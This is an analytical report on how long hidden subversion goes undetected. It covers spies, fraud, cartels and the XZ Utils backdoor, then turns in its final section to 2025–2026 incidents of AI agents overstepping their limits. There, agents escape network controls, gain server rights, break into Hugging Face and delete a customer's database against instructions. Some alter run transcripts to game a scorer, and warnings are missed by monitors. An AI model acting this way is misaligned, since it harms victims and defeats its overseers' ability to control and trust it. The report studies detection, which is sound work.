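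| Money trail | Ames, Gutiérrez Rebollo | 2 | 7 years 6 months for Ames, unknown for Gutiérrez Rebollo |
| Outside court, inquiry, press or political rival | Teamsters, Samper's campaign, South African ministries and state companies, SARS, Horizon | 5 | Weeks to about 30 years |
| Chance, including accidents | 737 MAX | 1 | 2 years 8 months |
| Routine monitoring | None | 0 | |
| Not public | Rocha | 1 | About 41 years |

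Some of these choices are debatable. Exposing Montes took an FBI lead as well as a colleague's suspicion, and exposing Rupp took both a defector and the CIA's films. Kuron surrendered, but only after the HVA had dissolved and its former officers were free to name him.

People or records from the other side exposed seven of the eleven moles. Five of those seven came to light because East Germany collapsed, so the pattern rests largely on one event.

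Routine checks exposed none of the 21 cases, partly because these are well-known cases, and a spy whom the FBI stops at the embassy gate seldom becomes famous. Larger studies have found that monitoring plays a bigger role.

### What larger studies found

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners regularly asks its members about employees they have caught cheating their employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection. A third lasted six months or less, and 5% lasted more than five years.

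Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15% and management reviews 13%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and customers and vendors supplied most of the rest. Only about one fraud in twenty came to light by accident.

Frauds that surveillance uncovered had lasted a median of six months, compared with 12 for those uncovered by tips and 24 for those the police reported to the organisation. ACFE concludes that active methods can find fraud up to four times faster than passive ones. Some of the difference may arise because surveillance catches the simple frauds and leaves the better-hidden ones for the police. Frauds also lasted longer when more senior people committed them, at eight months for ordinary employees, 14 for managers, and 23 for owners and executives.

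Most moles in the table stayed hidden far longer than a typical fraudster. Fraud leaves a shortfall in the accounts and sometimes an angry customer, but a spy who copies a document leaves the original in its file. A survey of fraud examiners also includes many small thefts, while the table contains mostly major scandals.

Frauds by whole companies are closer to institutional capture, because the people at the top may be involved. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who started the chain of events that exposed the fraud. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive known as its whistleblower.

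In the 152 cases that the company's own governance did not bring out, no single group dominated:

| Who exposed the fraud | Share |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 14.5% |
| Media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 7% |

Access to information helps explain these results. Employees and industry regulators come across evidence during their normal work, while a securities regulator has to look for it. Money matters too. American law gives people who report fraud against the government 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, compared with 14% in other industries.

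People who expose fraud without such a reward often suffer for it. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud somebody else exposed.

Taylor and Snow's database covers 139 Americans charged with spying during or just after the Cold War. The share of spies caught at their first attempt rose from 23% between 1945 and 1977 to 38% from 1978 onwards. Taylor and Snow did not count how often each route led to exposure.

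They attribute much of the rise to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which set up a secret court to approve wiretaps in national security cases. Before then, judges often rejected evidence from these wiretaps, and asking an ordinary court for a warrant could reveal the secret the government wanted to protect. The new court approved about 530 surveillance orders a year between 1980 and 1994, compared with about 177 a year that attorneys general approved without warrants between 1965 and 1974.

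The law probably helped, but the 1980s also brought the young amateurs whom Herbig described. The authorities intercepted a smaller share of spies after 1990, although the law was still in force.

Taylor and Snow were also struck by the spies' incompetence. Since 1976 at least 16 of them had phoned the Soviet embassy or walked in to offer secrets, and the FBI had met every one. Another threw a package of classified papers over the embassy wall, but the Soviets thought it was a bomb and called the fire department, which took the papers away. Routine monitoring therefore does catch spies, though mostly amateurs.

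### The Venona decrypts

In February 1943 Carter Clarke, an American army intelligence officer, ordered a small team to examine enciphered Soviet diplomatic cables. According to Haynes and Klehr in *Venona*, he wanted to learn whether Stalin was seeking a separate peace with Germany, not to find spies.

Soviet clerks enciphered each message by using a codebook to turn words into numbers, then adding random digits from a page of a "one-time pad". Only the sender and recipient had copies of the pad. Nobody can break such a message if the clerks use each page only once, but the Soviets had used some pages twice. Hatch (2022), in an article also called *Venona*, suggests that they did so because of the pressures of war, as German armies were approaching Moscow.

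The mistake let the Americans remove the random digits. Suppose two coded messages, A and B, share a key, K. The code-breakers hold A + K and B + K. Subtracting one from the other cancels K and leaves A − B. They can then guess that a common word appears in one message and check whether it produces something sensible in the other.

The codebreakers still had to reconstruct the codebook. An internal history by the NSA, America's code-breaking agency, credits Meredith Gardner with the breakthrough in December 1946. The cables used cover names for agents, so the FBI had to identify them from other details. One cable said that an agent called "Homer" had travelled from Washington to New York to see his pregnant wife, which identified him as Donald Maclean, a British diplomat. The decrypts also led to Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had given the Soviets atomic bomb secrets, and to Julius Rosenberg.

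Soviet intelligence learned about the project from William Weisband, who worked alongside the code-breakers, and from Philby, who saw the results in Washington. The Soviets could warn agents and stop making the mistake, but they could not take back cables the Americans had already copied. The work continued for decades. Robert Benson, an NSA historian, writes that the agency decided in 1978 to close the project by October 1980, and that its last two years still produced 39 first-time translations. About 350 people in the United States appear in the decrypts as having covert ties to Soviet intelligence, and roughly half remain unidentified.

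### Vasili Mitrokhin's archive

Mitrokhin was an archivist in the KGB's foreign intelligence directorate. In 1972 the directorate began moving its files to a new headquarters outside Moscow, and his job was to check and seal them. For the next twelve years he made notes on what he read and smuggled them out in his shoes and clothes. He typed them up at his country house and hid them in containers under the floor. He retired in 1984 and told nobody outside his family about the notes.

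In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, Mitrokhin took a sample of his notes to Riga, in newly independent Latvia. The American embassy turned him away, but the British embassy took him seriously. That November, MI6 brought him, his family and about 25,000 pages of his notes to Britain.

The notes exposed Melita Norwood, a secretary at a metals research association in London, who had passed documents on the British atomic project to Moscow. She spied from the 1930s until about 1972 and stayed hidden for more than fifty years before MI5 identified her. The public learned of her only in 1999, when she was 87. Britain never prosecuted her, partly because handwritten copies of KGB files were not enough to convict her.

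Robert Lipka sold NSA documents to the KGB while working as a clerk at the agency in the 1960s. Mitrokhin gave the Americans the lead. An FBI agent posing as a Russian officer then used what the bureau knew to get Lipka talking, and Lipka supplied much of the evidence himself. The FBI arrested him in 1996.

Mitrokhin could expose so many agents because his job gave him access to files that the KGB kept from its own officers. But his notes ended in 1984, the year before Ames and Hanssen approached the KGB, so the archive could not expose either of them.

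### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a free file-compression program that comes with most versions of Linux, the operating system that much of the internet runs on. Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer, maintained it unpaid and largely alone. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him small improvements. The two apparently never met.

In 2022, other accounts with almost no earlier online presence complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow, and pressed him to let somebody else take over. Collin replied that he had been struggling with his mental health and that Jia Tan might take a larger role. By early 2023, Jia Tan was publishing new versions of the program. That summer, Jia Tan also persuaded the maintainers of a Google testing service to switch off a check that might have revealed the later attack.

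In February 2024 Jia Tan hid malicious code in files that looked like test data. The code interfered with the software that administrators use to log in to Linux machines remotely, and could have let anyone with a particular secret key take control of an affected computer.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the code about five weeks later. While measuring the speed of a database, he noticed that remote logins were taking half a second longer than they should. He also remembered some odd error messages from a memory-checking tool. He traced both to XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March 2024. By then the code had reached several test versions of Linux but almost none of the stable versions that companies use.

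| From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First contribution, October 2021 | Discovery, March 2024 | 2 years 5 months |
| Malicious code, February 2024 | Discovery, March 2024 | 5 weeks |

The longer figure is the correct length of the hidden period if Jia Tan planned the attack from the beginning, which seems likely given the pressure on Collin. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or whether the name belonged to one person.

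Routine monitoring had already produced a warning early in March, when testers at a Linux distributor saw the same memory errors, but Jia Tan issued an update that appeared to fix them. Ames got past his first polygraph in much the same way.

Freund was lucky to be measuring the right thing, but he could investigate the delay only because the program's code was public. Otherwise, he might have noticed slow logins and never learned why. Another developer might have found the backdoor later, though a version without the delay would have been much harder to notice.

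### Routes that leave court records

The 21 cases in the table are known only because they reached a court, a public inquiry, the press or an opened archive, so the table favours some routes of discovery over others. Bank statements and confessions work well in front of a jury, but a government that learns of a mole from a decrypted cable or a source in Moscow may let him go free rather than reveal how it knows.

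A count of exposure routes based on trial records in 1990 would have missed Venona entirely, the American project that decrypted Soviet intelligence cables. Prosecutors convicted Julius Rosenberg without using the decrypts, which were the strongest evidence against him and which the NSA released only in 1995. Taylor and Snow left William Weisband out of their database because he was never charged with espionage, although they call him "a known spy". Theodore Hall, a physicist who had passed bomb secrets to Moscow, was never charged with any crime.

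Cases that ended in quiet dismissals are also missing. Only 54% of the frauds in ACFE's survey went to the police, and organisations that kept theirs private often cited internal discipline or fear of bad publicity. Dyck and colleagues drew their sample from shareholder lawsuits, so it misses frauds that a board stopped early. Many frauds are never found. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third come to light in normal times.

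### The cost of searching

Institutions could respond by hunting for moles before they have any evidence. James Angleton, who ran the CIA's counterintelligence staff from 1954 to 1974, did something close to this. In December 1961 Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer, defected and said that the KGB had an agent connected with the CIA, code-named "Sasha", whose surname began with K and who had served in Germany.

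Many people fitted that description. Peter Karlow, a CIA officer whose name began with K and who had worked in Germany, had to leave the agency in 1963. Investigators eventually looked at about forty officers and treated fourteen as serious suspects, but found no mole. Several of these officers lost promotions or good postings. In 1980 Congress passed a law allowing the CIA to compensate some of the victims. "Sasha" was probably Igor Orlov, a contract agent in Germany whom the CIA had already dropped.

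The hunt also damaged the CIA's work against the Soviet Union, because officers who suspected every Soviet volunteer of being a plant saw little value in new ones. Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1964, spent about three years in solitary confinement because CIA officers believed he was a plant. The agency later accepted that he was genuine. In Norway, a lead from Golitsyn prompted the police to arrest Ingeborg Lygre, a secretary who had worked at the country's embassy in Moscow. The real spy was another secretary, Gunvor Haavik, who kept working for the KGB until her arrest in 1977.

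Larry Wu-Tai Chin, a CIA translator, spied for China throughout James Angleton's time in charge of the agency's counterintelligence. In Angleton's defense, nobody has since found a Soviet mole among the CIA's senior staff of those years. Taylor and Snow repeat a reviewer's suggestion that it may have been hard to find spies like Ames while searching for spies like Philby.

The hunt for Ames worked better than the one based on Golitsyn's description, partly because it began with known losses, whereas the description fitted loyal officers as easily as a traitor. Starting from known losses can still lead investigators to the wrong person, as when the FBI pursued Brian Kelley for Hanssen's crimes.

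Angleton's failed hunt may also have slowed the next one by making it disreputable to suspect colleagues. In *Spy Hunters in a High-Trust Society*, Ingesson (2024) contrasts the reluctance of American intelligence agencies to suspect their own people in the 1980s with the willingness of Swedish counterintelligence officers to suspect even senior colleagues. The Swedish public also willingly helped these officers, which Ingesson attributes to high trust in the Security Service.

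## From caught cases to all cases: correcting the durations

Even a service that searches well finds only some of its moles, and the ones it finds may not be typical. How long famous cases stayed hidden, such as Ames's seven and a half years, can therefore be a misleading guide to how long subversion usually lasts. Economists who study price-fixing and accounting fraud have the same problem with much larger samples, and some of their methods apply here.

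### How caught cases mislead

The cases nobody caught are missing from the record. Suppose a foreign service has ten moles inside an institution. Five are careless, and the institution catches each of them after two years. The other five retire undetected after 20 years. The average career in the record is two years, but the average across all ten moles is 11 years.

Caught cases can overstate how long manipulation typically stays hidden, as well as understate it. Suppose that, of ten infiltrators, five are amateurs who lose their nerve and quit after a month, before anyone notices them, and the institution catches the other five after ten years. The average among caught cases is ten years, while the true average is about five.

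Cases that began recently have not had time to become long. Suppose that two moles start work at the beginning of every year from 2006 to 2015, and that one lasts two years and the other eight. A researcher who counts the careers that have ended by the close of 2015 will find nine two-year careers and three eight-year ones. Long careers are half of all the careers but only a quarter of those the researcher finds.

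The same cut-off affects Herbig's count of American spies, which stops at 2015. No one who began after 2010 could have spied for five years by then. The count also leaves out spies who began earlier and were still hidden in 2015, including many of those with the longest careers.

Excluding people whom the authorities intercepted, the share who spied for five years or more fell from 42% among those who began in the 1980s to 25% among those who began later. If spies after 1990 were exactly as hard to catch as those of the 1980s, began at an even pace, and stopped only when discovered, at a constant yearly rate, about 32% of those in the record by the end of 2015 would have lasted five years or more. On this rough calculation, the 2015 cut-off explains ten of the 17 points. The other seven could easily be chance, since the recent group contains only about 48 people who passed anything.

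A count taken on one date, like that of East Germany's agents in 1988, has the opposite bias, because it includes too many long careers. Suppose a service recruits ten agents every year, nine of whom last one year and one of whom lasts 20. On any given day it has nine short-term agents and 20 long-term ones, so long-term agents are 10% of its recruits but 69% of those serving. The wave of exposures when East Germany collapsed was, in effect, another such count, which is one reason it included agents who had lasted as long as Gast and Rupp.

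### The exposure rate

These distortions are easier to reason about with an exposure rate than with an average duration. The exposure rate is the probability per year that someone discovers a given hidden case. If it stays constant at r, the share of cases still hidden after t years is e^(−rt).

At a constant detection rate of 0.15 a year, a figure that cartel researchers have often used, half of the cases come to light within 4.6 years (the natural logarithm of 2, 0.693, divided by 0.15). After ten years 22% are still hidden, and after twenty years 5%. A constant rate also means that a mole who has already lasted ten years has the same chance of getting through the next year as a new one.

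Some infiltrators are much more careful than others. Imagine 100 of them, of whom 50 are careless, with an exposure rate of 0.5 per year, and 50 are careful, with a rate of 0.05. At the start the average rate is 0.275. After five years about four careless ones and 39 careful ones remain hidden, and their average rate is 0.093. After ten years hardly any careless ones are left and the average is 0.055. The average falls only because the careless tend to be caught sooner, not because anyone gets better at hiding.

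| Exposure rate per year | Half discovered within | Still hidden after 10 years | Still hidden after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2.3 years | 5% | Under 1% |
| 0.15 | 4.6 years | 22% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 13.9 years | 61% | 37% |
| 0.02 | 34.7 years | 82% | 67% |
| Half at 0.50, half at 0.05 | 3.6 years | 31% | 18% |

The mixed group has a shorter median than the group with a constant rate of 0.15, yet more than three times as many of its members are still hidden after twenty years. A short median can therefore coexist with a large minority of cases that go on for decades. Of the 57 people caught in the first five years, 46 would be careless, so an investigator who built a profile from them would mostly learn how to catch careless people.

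### What price-fixing cartels show

A cartel is a group of competing firms that agree to keep prices high. It resembles a small ring of infiltrators in that its members hide it, any of them can betray it, and it can end without outsiders finding out. Court cases also give start and end dates for hundreds of cartels.

In *Price Fixing*, Bryant and Eckard (1991) used the durations of cartels in 184 US Justice Department prosecutions from 1961 to 1988 to estimate that a cartel's chance of getting caught was at most 13% to 17% a year. Many later writers dropped the "at most" and treated 15% as the yearly chance that the authorities catch a cartel.

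*What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?* (Harrington and Wei, 2017) showed that studying only caught cartels does not necessarily bias estimates of how long cartels last. In its model, each year a cartel may collapse by itself, perhaps because a member cheats, or the authorities may discover it. If all cartels run the same risks, the authorities are in effect drawing at random from cartels of every age, so the average duration of the caught cartels equals the average duration of all cartels.

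But durations show only how fast cartels end, not how they end. The table shows three imaginary economies in which cartels end at the same rate, 17% a year. In all three, the authorities are as likely to discover a cartel in the year it collapses as in any other.

| Yearly chance of discovery | Yearly chance of collapse | Average duration, caught or not | Share ever caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 0% | 5.9 years | 100% |
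| 9% | 8.8% | 5.9 years | 53% |
| 1% | 16.2% | 5.9 years | 6% |

A researcher who knew only how long caught cartels lasted could not tell these economies apart. Yet in 2014 a group of economists told an American appeals court that estimates of this kind suggested more than two-thirds of conspiracies go undetected. Harrington admits that he misread the 15% himself in an earlier paper.

The durations of caught cartels are biased when cartels differ from one another. Caught cartels are shorter-lived than average if cartels differ only in how easily the authorities find them, and longer-lived if they differ only in stability, because fragile cartels fall apart before anyone notices them. In Harrington and Wei's simulations, the error was usually below 20%, but it reached about 35% when stability varied widely and discovery was rare.

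They then applied the model to 224 caught American cartels that began between 1960 and 1985 and lasted 5.8 years on average. They estimated that a cartel had about a 17% chance of ending in any year. The average for all cartels, caught or not, was probably between 5.3 and 6.8 years, so the average for caught cartels was a fair estimate for all of them.

They also tried cartels that began between 1985 and 2004, but learned almost nothing because too few of the long ones had ended by the time the data stopped. When they removed every cartel that had lasted more than ten years from the older sample, it became nearly useless too. Studies of recent spies may have the same problem, because the longest cases provide much of the information and enter the data last.

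Two assumptions in the study make its reassuring result harder to apply to moles. Harrington and Wei limited how much cartels could differ, because a group with almost no chance of collapsing or being discovered would have an infinite average duration. That limit is sensible for firms that have to keep agreeing on prices, but a lone mole who needs nobody's agreement may belong to such a group. They also took the official start dates as correct, although prosecutors often negotiate these with the defendants or use the earliest surviving evidence. True cartel durations are therefore probably somewhat longer, as they are for spies whose first act nobody can date.

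Evidence from outside the caught cases can help separate discovery from collapse. Harrington and Wei cite a study of Finnish cartels from 1951 to 1990, when cartels were legal there, which estimated that only about 4% ended each year. If illegal American cartels had been as stable, discovery would account for 13 or 14 points of the 17%, and most of them would have been caught. But legal cartels were probably more stable because their members could meet openly, so discovery probably accounts for less than that.

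### Counting undetected fraud after Arthur Andersen

To find out how many cases nobody catches, researchers need an event that exposes the hidden ones. Dyck and colleagues used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. When the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen was auditing about a fifth of large listed American companies. All of them had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to examine the books closely. Journalists and short sellers were also looking for similar frauds.

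The study compares 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. It counts only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003, so the companies could not have behaved better in anticipation of the scrutiny. If Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, and if the scrutiny exposed everything they had hidden, the share of misconduct found in normal times is the rate of exposed misconduct among other companies divided by the rate among Andersen's former clients.

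For accounting restatements, in which a company corrects its published accounts for more than a clerical error, the results imply that 51 former Andersen clients (14.4%) and 117 other companies (4.9%) had to restate. Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives 0.34. For securities fraud that auditors exposed, the same ratio was 0.29, although this rests on only 21 cases. The best combined estimate was 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45). Two broader measures, which cover enforcement by the securities regulator and shareholder lawsuits, gave 0.52 and 0.47.

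The scrutiny probably missed some of the misconduct at Andersen's former clients, because about a quarter of them kept the same audit partner, who had moved to the new firm. The true share is therefore probably lower than 0.33. If the scrutiny found four-fifths of the misconduct, the estimate falls to about 0.26.

The estimate could instead be too low if Andersen's clients had more to hide than other companies. The study tested this with eight measures of actual or likely misconduct from 1998 to 2000 and found no significant sign of it. Restatements were slightly more common among Andersen's clients, at 16.4% against 13.7%, but the difference could be chance. If it was real, the estimate for restatements rises from 0.34 to 0.40.

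Strictly, the comparison measures what share of the misconduct hidden in late 2001 would normally have come out within about two years. One third in 25 months corresponds to an exposure rate of about 0.19 a year, and if the rest had kept surfacing at that rate, most of it would have come out eventually. Dyck and colleagues think the extra scrutiny found cases that would otherwise have stayed hidden. If it had merely found them sooner, fewer should have turned up at former Andersen clients than at other companies from 2004 to 2006, and they found no clear difference. The evidence is reasonable, but the numbers are small for everything except restatements.

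### Grimes's model of leaks

The risk of exposure grows with the number of people who know a secret as well as with time, because each of them can reveal it. Grimes (2016) tried to quantify this in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. He wanted to show that the conspiracies alleged in popular theories, such as NASA faking the moon landings, would have involved too many people to stay secret.

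The main quantity in his model is p, the probability that a given participant exposes the secret in a given year, on purpose or by accident. With N participants, the probability that at least one does so in a year is φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N. The probability that the secret has come out within t years is 1 − e^(−φt). This is again a constant exposure rate, but it depends on the number of participants.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed. The US National Security Agency's PRISM programme collected internet communications. In the Tuskegee study, American health officials withheld penicillin from black men with syphilis. Managers at the FBI's forensic laboratory ignored warnings from one of its scientists, Frederic Whitehurst, that its methods were unsound. Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out.

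| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| FBI forensic laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

With the lowest value of p, a conspiracy that wants to keep its chance of exposure below 5% can have at most about 2,500 members to last five years, 1,257 for ten and 125 for a century. A faked moon landing involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would almost certainly have come out within four years.

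Critics quickly found that Grimes had mistakenly used the formula for a constant rate in cases where the number of conspirators shrinks as they die. His graphs therefore showed the probability that a conspiracy had been exposed rising for some decades and then falling, which is impossible because a secret that has come out cannot become secret again. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the changing rate over time. A critic of the paper in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) pointed out that statisticians had had methods for changing rates since 1972. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* accepts that bigger and older conspiracies are more likely to come out, but argues that the error invalidates the model.

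That judgement seems too harsh for conspiracies of constant size, where the original formula needed no correction. Even there, the formula has a smaller flaw because Grimes treats φ, a probability that cannot exceed 1, as a rate. No conspiracy in his model can therefore reach a 95% chance of exposure in less than three years, even if everyone on Earth takes part. For groups of a few thousand, the resulting error is negligible.

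The data are a more serious weakness. All three secrets came out, so they may have been leakier than average. Grimes accepts this but thinks he offset it by counting whole workforces when far fewer people knew. If only 300 people at the National Security Agency had understood PRISM, p would be a hundred times higher. The Tuskegee study was hardly a secret, since its doctors published results in medical journals, so its 25 years mostly reflect how long it took for someone to object effectively. Even in Grimes's own figures, the highest p is sixty times the lowest. Using the highest cuts the largest group that could keep a secret for ten years, at a 5% risk of exposure, from 1,257 people to about 20.

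### Moles, networks and what no data can fix

For a lone mole, the most useful correction is to separate exposure from other reasons for stopping, since the number of participants matters little. Each year 17% of Herbig's established spies stopped, as did 17% of cartels, but both figures include cases that ended without discovery. If discovery caused a quarter of the spies' endings, as it may have among East Germany's agents, the exposure rate for an established mole would be about 0.045 a year, and half would still be hidden after 15 years. If it caused a tenth, the median time to exposure would be about 38 years, longer than most careers.

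For the East German agents, an exposure rate below 0.02 per year implies a median time to exposure above 35 years. Neither calculation is precise, and the American one uses a West German proportion. Both suggest that many moles who survive their first year will retire before anyone finds them, and that the famous cases that lasted 15 or 20 years may not be unusually long.

Large networks need the correction for size, but they can survive leaks, whereas in Grimes's model one leak ends the conspiracy. By the end of its existence, the East German foreign intelligence service had roughly 20,000 staff, agents and helpers. With Grimes's lowest p, the model would predict about three leaks over the service's 38 years, even if it had been that large throughout. At least four of its officers defected, and the network survived. The correction should therefore count only the people who know enough to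 expose the whole operation, and a well-run service keeps that number very small. For an open secret such as the mafia's hold on the Teamsters, the number of people who knew hardly mattered.

Caught cases, however many there are, are not enough to estimate how many moles have an exposure rate close to zero. Adding 20 or 200 moles who could never be caught to the mixed group of 100 described earlier would leave the record of discoveries unchanged, but it would raise the true share still hidden after twenty years from 18% to 32% or 73%. Only an event such as Andersen's fall or the opening of an archive can put a limit on the number of such moles, and that limit holds only for the institutions and years the event covers.

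## How long AI agents' unauthorised acts went unnoticed in 2025 and 2026

AI companies keep detailed records of what their models do in tests, so they can search old records for acts that nobody noticed at the time. They had a strong reason to search after OpenAI admitted in July 2026 that its agents had broken into another company. An agent is an AI model that works through a long task by itself, running commands and using tools. Its acts are unauthorised if they go beyond what the people running it allowed.

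The best-known cases of 2025 were discovered without a search because their effects were obvious. In July, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of a customer, the software investor Jason Lemkin, after he had told it to change nothing. Lemkin noticed almost at once and made the incident public himself. At the end of the year, a research team linked to Alibaba reported that firewall alerts had led it to an agent in training that was using the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency.

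In the main cases of 2026 the victim, the developer and the public learned of the act at different times.

| Case | First act | Victim's first notice | Developer's discovery that its own system was responsible | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 July, after reaching the internet on 8 July | Between 11 and 13 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
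| Anthropic's models at three organisations | April for the earliest | Two of the three had noticed nothing before Anthropic's review | 23 to 24 July | 30 July |
| Unnamed companies' models at Indian organisations | No date given | Only when the AI companies told them | No date given | 15 October |

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of their safeguards for the test. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the agents' first successful connection to the internet in this episode to 8 July. From 11 to 13 July they broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, and took credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private collections of source code.

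Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within about two days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week", which points to Monday 13 July. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection nearer 11 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests a warning may have waited over the weekend.

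By 16 July Hugging Face knew that an AI system had attacked it, but neither it nor OpenAI knew whose system it was. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its research network. Staff traced the activity to the tests and found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left behind.

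On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel those credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because the attacker had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Each company's records contained part of the evidence, but nobody had compared them. OpenAI made its first public statement on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

Outside reporting supports these dates. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf as saying that the two companies first spoke about the agent's role around 20 July. The report's unnamed sources put the agents' first attempt to leave the test environment at about 9 July, a day later than OpenAI's record. They also said that OpenAI often runs several tests at once, which produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle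 to keep up. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the report contained several inaccuracies but did not name any.

### The warnings OpenAI had before the break-in

OpenAI's agents had been going beyond their instructions for two months before they reached Hugging Face. On 8 May an agent in training, which OpenAI had accidentally given an impossible task, tried and failed to break through a control that kept it off the internet. Within days other agents were leaving one another notes on an internal server, and these notes grew into an improvised message board. On 26 May agents reached the internet without permission, and around the same time an OpenAI team saw some of this activity.

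A security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and found that agents were using the server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the server. Responders then found that agents had gained administrator rights on it, took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew of. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

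| From | To | Length | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt to get past a control, 8 May | First warning, about 26 May | 18 days | How soon someone at OpenAI saw a sign |
| First warning, about 26 May | OpenAI's link to Hugging Face, 20 July | 55 days | How long the signs went without a full explanation |
| Alert, 27 June | Break-in, 11 July | 14 days | Time in which stopping the tests might have prevented it |
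| Break-in, 11 July | OpenAI's link to Hugging Face, 20 July | 9 days | Hidden period of the break-in, for OpenAI |

How long the misconduct went unnoticed depends heavily on the discovery date chosen. On 27 June the responders knew what was causing the alert and could have stopped the test. If that counts as discovery, the agents' misconduct inside OpenAI stayed hidden for 50 days, and OpenAI then let it continue. But the responders had seen a test making odd use of a server, and had no evidence yet that the agents would attack another company. OpenAI writes that even in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board, and concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

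The report also describes an earlier, smaller intrusion that drew much less attention. On 26 May, other agents found six Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and used them to create files and run a small program on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the July break-in, and Hugging Face did not mention it when it disclosed the July attack. The May intrusion became public only after OpenAI had gone back through its records, whereas the noisier July attack became public within days.

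### What METR could and could not check

OpenAI let three outsiders work there for six days in July and August to examine the agents' behaviour. Two were from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of the agents on the board took part in the attack.

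Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible as set, and they worked together on ways to make the test's automatic scorer pass them anyway. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They were not trying to control Hugging Face. Some recognised in their written reasoning that the attack went beyond their task, but joined in anyway.

Some agents also tried to falsify the record, whereas Hanssen could only search the FBI's files for his own name. The agents looked for ways to alter the transcripts of their runs because they wrongly believed the scorer would read them. METR found altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. They meant to deceive the scorer, and METR describes no plan to stay hidden from OpenAI for months, but the changes could also have misled a security team that relied on the same transcripts.

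METR's account covers what the agents did in much more detail than how OpenAI noticed. OpenAI chose the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and almost every transcript METR reviewed came from 7 July or later. The review did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the dates of its warnings in May and June, although it had little reason to invent warnings that embarrass it.

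The roughly 1,300 transcripts were each extremely long, so METR also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it calls often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, but METR writes that, except where noted, the removals took out nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

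### Anthropic's search of its old records

Anthropic found its cases only after OpenAI had disclosed its own. On 23 July it began reviewing transcripts of past cybersecurity tests, and it suspended all such tests that day when it saw signs that models had reached the internet. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. It told the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The review covered more than 141,000 test runs, according to Chan (2026), *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

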